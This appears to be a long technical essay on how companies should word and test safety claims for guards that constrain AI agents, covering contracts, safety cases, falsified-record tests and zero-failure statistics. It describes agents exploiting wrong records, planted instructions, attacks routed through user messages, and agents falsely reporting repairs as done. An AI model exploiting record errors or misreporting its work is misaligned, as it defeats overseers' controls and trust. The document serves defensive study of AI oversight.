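The cloud company can choose among several guards that support different promises. One that allows five jobs a day at up to $200 each keeps daily spending within $1,000, while one that relies on the agent's cost reports between ledger checks can let daily spending reach $1,800. The company could advertise both as "a $1,000 daily limit", so it has to state what its claim covers and what it depends on for customers to know which one they are getting.

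### Seven parts of a claim

For deletions, using the sources chosen earlier, a complete claim might look like this:

| Part | The company's claim about deletions |
|---|---|
| Harm excluded | The agent deletes a volume that serves production or has no backup |
| Actions covered | Requests to the provider to delete a volume |
| Facts used | Whether the volume serves production; whether a backup exists |
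| Writer of each fact | Operators set the inventory field; the backup service writes its catalogue |
| Assumptions | Only the guard holds credentials that can delete volumes; both records are correct; the provider checks the field and deletes the volume in one step; the backup stays locked until then |
| Remaining exposure | The agent can still overwrite files on a volume; a backup may fail to restore |
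| Events that end the claim | The agent gains the right to edit the field or delete volumes; the provider changes how deletion works; the company changes its rules |

It can be hard to define which actions a safety claim covers. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) works through the case of an agent that tests a client's websites for security flaws. The client permits up to 10,000 web requests, only to its own domain and only of the types GET and HEAD, which normally read a page without changing anything. If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another domain, requesting the page is allowed but following the redirect is not, so the guard has to check the two requests separately. The guard also has to intercept requests before they are encrypted, because a guard in the operating system can identify the server the agent is contacting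 but can't distinguish a GET from a forbidden POST in encrypted traffic. The 10,000 limit must apply to the requests actually sent, not to the agent's own count.

David and colleagues divide the remaining exposure by how much they can guarantee. They can prove that the agent stays within the client's domain if the guard intercepts every request. They can only make harmful content inside a permitted request less likely, because an attacker may be able to bypass the checks for it. They leave secrets encoded in the timing of requests out of scope.

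A safety claim that omits these limits can badly mislead a customer. *LEANGUARD* checks only tool calls, so it can't stop attacks that work through what the agent tells its user. Such attacks succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

Which events end a safety claim also depends on who writes the facts the guard checks. Baheri and Wei say their certificate holds as long as the environment, interface, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. Replacing the language model doesn't end it, but if the guard relies on anything the agent writes, the company has to add "we replace the model" to its list of events that end the claim.

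### Four strengths of claim

Claims about a guarded agent differ most in how they treat recorded facts. An *effect claim* limits what really happens without relying on any record of the outside world. A *trusted-source claim* also concerns real effects, but it holds only if certain named records are correct. A *record claim* says that the agent's actions matched the reported state, which may be false. A *detection claim* promises only that someone will find a violation afterwards. The cloud company could make any of them, and each has a misleading version:

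| Type | Sound wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effect claim | "The agent can't spend more than $1,000 a day, whatever it reports, as long as every job passes through the guard, the guard allows five a day and the provider stops each at $200." | "The agent can't overspend under any circumstances." |
| Trusted-source claim | "The agent can't delete a volume that lacks a backup, as long as the backup service's catalogue is correct and only the guard can delete volumes." | "The guard verifies every backup before a deletion." |
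| Record claim | "The guard allows a deletion only if the agent's log lists a backup. Nobody checks the log." | "The agent can't delete a volume that lacks a backup." |
| Detection claim | "We compare spending with the ledger every 15 minutes and stop new jobs once it reaches $1,000. It can reach $1,800 first." | "Continuous monitoring keeps spending under $1,000 a day." |

The misleading effect claim leaves out the provider's limit. If the provider raised that limit to $400 per job, five jobs could cost $2,000. "Verifies every backup" suggests somebody has tested the backups, but the guard has only looked them up in a catalogue. The misleading record claim is the trusted-source claim without its condition, and a customer can't tell from the sentence that the agent wrote the log.

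*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a trusted-source claim for a rover that repairs equipment at a simulated Moon base. A language model plans the repairs, partly from an inventory record that may be wrong. The rover may act on an unchecked assumption if it can undo the action, for example by going to collect a spare part from its recorded location. Removing a power module from a live unit can't be undone because it ruins the connector, so the control software first checks every condition by measurement and waits for permission from Earth. The theorem is that no irreversible action starts while one of its conditions is false, whatever the model proposes and even if every entry in the inventory record is false. It assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that each action changes only what its description lists.

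Even this theorem rests on assumptions, but trusting a sensor is better justified than trusting the agent because engineers can measure a sensor's error rate before launch, and a new language model won't change it. Huang and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.72% for the rover's observations, then tried higher rates in simulation. They found no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, 2 in 1,000 trials at 5%, and 4 in 1,000 at 10%. An agent's past accuracy gives no comparable safety margin, because a new model or a planted instruction can change how it reports. Relying on the agent's reports is also partly circular, since the company installed the guard in case the agent was wrong.

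The rover's safety margin covers random errors but not errors an attacker chooses, such as those in Xia's power grid. A trusted-source claim should therefore include who can write to the source as well as how accurate it has been.

A record claim that comes with a proof can look like a claim about the world. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a guard that keeps a symbolic state, its own description of the situation, and updates it after each tool call. The theorem shows that if every tool's contract is sound and a chosen property is true of the starting description, the property stays true of every later description. A company might choose the property "no volume is deleted without a backup", but to apply the theorem to real volumes, it would also have to show that the description matches them. A record claim can still help after an accident, because if the guard demonstrably followed its rules,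 investigators can concentrate on how the false entry got into the record.

A detection claim needs a time limit and a maximum loss, because otherwise even a yearly check would satisfy it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example of the harm from late detection. While diagnosing a failed software release, an agent may select a different version of the software or redirect customers' traffic, but it must not send customers to unreviewed code. Each step is harmless alone, but together they can send customers to unreviewed code, and a check of the final state finds the violation only after customers are using it. The paper counts violations found at that stage separately from those the guard prevented.

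### The weakest necessary fact

The deletion rule uses two facts, and a company may have a good source for only one of them. Suppose operators set the production field, but the guard gets its backup information from the agent's messages. The company can then make only a record claim about backups, and therefore about the whole rule, even if it improves the inventory further.

Which facts are necessary depends on the harm. Suppose the company only wants to rule out the permanent loss of production data, which happens only if the agent deletes a production volume that has no backup. The guard allows a deletion only if the records list the volume as both outside production and backed up, so one correct record is enough to prevent the loss. The company can therefore make a trusted-source claim about this narrower harm based on the inventory alone, even though the agent reports the backups. But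 it has to give up the claim that staging volumes always have backups before the agent deletes them.

When each source is right only most of the time, the combined claim can be weaker than any of its parts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a standard bound for this. If n facts are each correct with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

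P(all are correct) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1).

The bound holds even if the errors are related. If the production field is right for 99% of the volumes the agent asks to delete and the catalogue is right for 98%, both are right for at least 97%.

The words "that the agent asks to delete" matter because the labels on those items may be less accurate than the labels across the whole inventory. If 99% of all labels are right but the agent requests deletions only from the other 1%, every label the check relies on is wrong. An agent can exploit errors in a trusted record without being able to write to it, either by finding the errors itself or by following instructions from an attacker who has found them.

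### Contracts between components

Engineers have a formal way of writing conditional claims, called an assume-guarantee contract. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply it to agents. A contract consists of the variables it mentions, a set of behaviours A that the component may assume of its surroundings, and a set of behaviours G that it guarantees in return. A component M with possible behaviours ⟦M⟧ satisfies the contract if

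⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā contains every behaviour outside A. In words, every run must either keep the guarantee or break the assumption. In one of their examples, a policy service must supply valid authorization information, and the agent must then issue refunds only within the authorized limit.

Under this definition, if the backup catalogue is wrong, the assumption fails and the guard satisfies its contract whatever it does. The company could truthfully say that its guard had met its contract on every deletion, even on a day when a customer lost all their data.

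Xiao and colleagues' system therefore reports a failed assumption and a broken guarantee as different results, though during a run it blocks the agent's action in either case. It can detect only failures that show up in the events and data it monitors. For instance, it could react to a catalogue that returned an error, but not to a false entry that looked like a true one.

The definition of a valid environment provides another check on the wording. An environment is valid for a contract only if everything it can do satisfies the contract's assumption. Suppose the company writes, "The agent can't exceed $1,000 a day, provided the ledger always includes every job that has started." Its provider posts charges six hours late, so the condition fails whenever a job has just begun. The guarantee is logically true, but it doesn't limit how much the agent can spend at this provider.

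If a safety claim depends on a condition that can be met and checked, the condition gives the company a short list of things to inspect, such as who can edit the production field and which credentials can delete volumes. Once those things are in order, the claim holds for any agent behind the guard, including one that an attacker controls. Omitting the condition would make the claim sound stronger without making the system safer. Agents can still do useful work under a conditional guarantee. The lunar rover completed 20 of 21 repairs and deliveries that involved unforeseen faults, while established space software running procedures written in advance completed none.

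Contracts can also connect the parts of a larger system. In the design by Bensalem and colleagues, a plan for a care-home robot passes through three layers. One checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, another checks that the robot may operate in its current surroundings, and the last controls its physical movement. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The cloud company could link its components in the same way. The inventory team would guarantee that only operators can set the production field. The code that reads the inventory would assume this and guarantee that the guard receives the current value, which the guard would then assume. If the inventory team later gave the agent permission to edit the field, the team would break a written guarantee, and everyone responsible for a later component would know that their own guarantee no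 longer held.

### The claim as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, and their use has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI. Engineers keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

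The company's seven-part claim could be the top-level claim in such a case. Each assumption would then become a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. A list of permissions would show who can edit the production field, and regular test restores would show that the backups work. The company would reopen the case if any of the listed events that end the claim occurred.

Mathematical proof is good evidence for some of these smaller claims but no evidence for others. David and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the core of their theory, and they point out that this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions. It can't show that a deployed guard intercepts every request. Palumbo and colleagues make the corresponding assumption about their own guard more concrete. Their guard connects to the agent's software at particular points in the code.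 Complete mediation and accurate facts both depend on those points covering every route by which an action can leave the system and every place that produces a relevant event. A list of these points gives an auditor something to inspect, unlike a general claim that the guard sees everything.

### Tests that include false reports

The company also needs to test whether the guard depends on facts that the agent writes. In each test, it changes only the records, keeps the real situation and the tool call the same, and checks whether the guard's decision changes.

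| Test | What the tester does | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Falsify | Writes "backup complete" in the agent's log when volume 17 has no backup | The guard blocks the deletion |
| Withhold | Removes the label from a production volume | The guard blocks the deletion |
| Delay | Starts a job and holds back its charge for six hours | The guard counts the job at its $200 maximum |
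| Replay | Submits an operator's approval that the agent has already used | The guard blocks the change |
| Share a fault | Corrupts the database from which two inventories copy their entries | The guard doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation from two sources |

The tester should try changing every field that the agent can write, including tags, timestamps, cost estimates and descriptions. If changing a field turns a refusal into a permission, the company has only a record claim for the fact in that field. A change that turns a permission into a refusal does not harm safety.

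A guard that blocked everything would pass all these tests, so each one needs a matching case in which the guard should allow the action. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) builds such pairs to test software that judges agents' work. In one pair, both agents deny having sent anything outside the company, but only one record contains an outgoing message. In another, the tester alters a value in the stored state and leaves the agent's report of it unchanged. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged over 13 kinds of fault:

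score = (1/13) × Σ (D_f − F_f).

Software that raised an alarm every time would have D_f = F_f = 1 and score zero.

Passing one kind of test is little evidence of passing the others. In the study of self-generated subgoals, the researchers ran 48 cases in which the agent's plan drifted away from its task, each matched with a harmless one. Their full system prevented every forbidden outcome and completed every harmless task. A comparison guard that checked the whole history of actions stopped every sequence the policy ruled out, but it let all the operations through in 11 cases where the problem was something else, such as out-of-date information or a resource limit. Similarly, a guard could catch every falsified entry and still accept an out-of-date one.

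The false entries used in testing also have to be correctly formatted. *PatchBoard* (2026) reports injecting 200 instances each of five kinds of fault into systems where several agents share a record. Some were badly formatted or unauthorized updates, and others were false claims in the correct format. An ordinary format check would reject "backup: 17 GB/yes/??" but accept "backup: yes" even when no backup exists, so a company that tested only with malformed entries would not learn whether its system catches false ones.

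The tester needs an accurate record that the guard can't read. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places software between agents and their tools to delay responses or replace their contents. The software records each fault in a separate file, which the fault detector never receives. Without a separate record, the tester might judge the guard's decisions by the same falsified log that the guard read.

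Testers can sometimes get an agent to produce a false report instead of writing one themselves. *Incident-Arena* (2026) set agents to repair a database while a program outside their reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agents had to say whether they had solved the problem, and in 11 of 17 episodes they reported success. Each of these agents had made a test entry that worked during the second before the fault returned, so the false reports were mistakes, not deception. Checks of the database itself rejected all 11 reports. Without the interfering program, all 17 agents made the repair and reported it correctly.

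Simulated faults can be easier to catch than natural ones. *CatchBench* (2026) created 82 cases of stale information by editing records of coding agents' work so that a step appeared to rely on an earlier version of a file. A detector ranked the altered step first in every case and raised no alarm on 188 unedited runs. But the benchmark contained no natural cases for comparison, and its developers had adjusted their methods on the same data. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a tool that checks evidence before accepting code repairs similarly passed all 35 fault tests. The paper rightly treats this as evidence that the software follows its specification, not that it works well in practice.

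Some tests should deliberately break the claim's assumptions. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* tests ordinary faults such as missing evidence, but it also tests a checker that accepts a wrong result 65% of the time. The paper's guarantee assumes an adequate checker, so the second kind of test shows how the system behaves outside the guarantee. The cloud company could put a false entry in the backup catalogue. It should expect the guard to allow the deletion, because the claim assumes that the catalogue is correct. The test would show how much damage follows and how soon someone notices.

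A guard that passes every test may still depend on an agent-written field for some combination of values that nobody tried. Six yes-or-no fields have only 64 combinations, so the company can test them all, but it can't test every possible free-text entry. The surest solution is to design the guard so that its code never receives the agent's text and no wording can affect the decision.

### What a run without failures proves

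If the guard contains a language model, or its claim is statistical, the company may want to report how many tests it ran without a failure. Suppose each of n independent tests has the same probability p of a failure. The probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. The factor of 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996.

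Baheri and Wei ran seven agents behind their guard for 150 episodes each, and none caused harm. For each agent, this gives an upper bound of 3/150, or 2%, on the probability of harm. Pooling all 1,050 episodes gives 3/1,050, or about 0.29%, but this bound applies only to the average across the seven agents. If six of them never caused harm and the seventh did in 2% of episodes, the average would still be 0.29%. A company that uses only one of these agents should quote the 2%.

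Even the 2% limit depends on the mix of episodes. Each episode had a 30% chance of containing a planted malicious instruction, and 39 of the 150 did. Zero failures across those 39 episodes would give an upper bound of about 7% on the probability of harm. This is the relevant figure if an attacker plants an instruction every time.

For false reports, n = 0 and the formula gives a limit of 100%, which isn't useful. The agents in these tests couldn't forge the confirmation that the guard checked, so none of the 1,050 episodes could include a false one. A company that let its agent write the confirmations therefore couldn't cite these episodes in support of its own guard.

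The agent may also make too few false reports on its own to test the guard well. If it wrongly reported a backup in 1% of episodes, 1,050 episodes would contain about ten false reports. Correct refusals in all ten would still be compatible with a guard that lets through 26% of false reports. The company would learn far more from the same number of tests by inserting a false report into every one.

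The direction of the falsehood also matters. In the lunar simulations, the safe control software carried out no hazardous action in 21,000 trials with correct sensors, including 1,000 in which every entry in the inventory record was false. Huang, Wei and colleagues ran the same trials with a weaker rule, which allowed any action whose conditions weren't known to be false. It carried out a hazardous action in about 7% of trials, so the trials could expose an unsafe rule. But false entries in the record supplied the false condition in only 12 of the 2,033 trials in which the weaker rule carried out a hazardous action. It did so less often when every entry was false (4.5% of trials) than when every entry was true (7.9%).

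The proof covers any set of false entries, but random ones turned out to be a weak test. To test whether the cloud guard can withstand a dishonest agent, a tester should falsify the records that could make it allow an action it should block, by marking production volumes as staging, listing backups that don't exist and lowering the spending total just before a large job.
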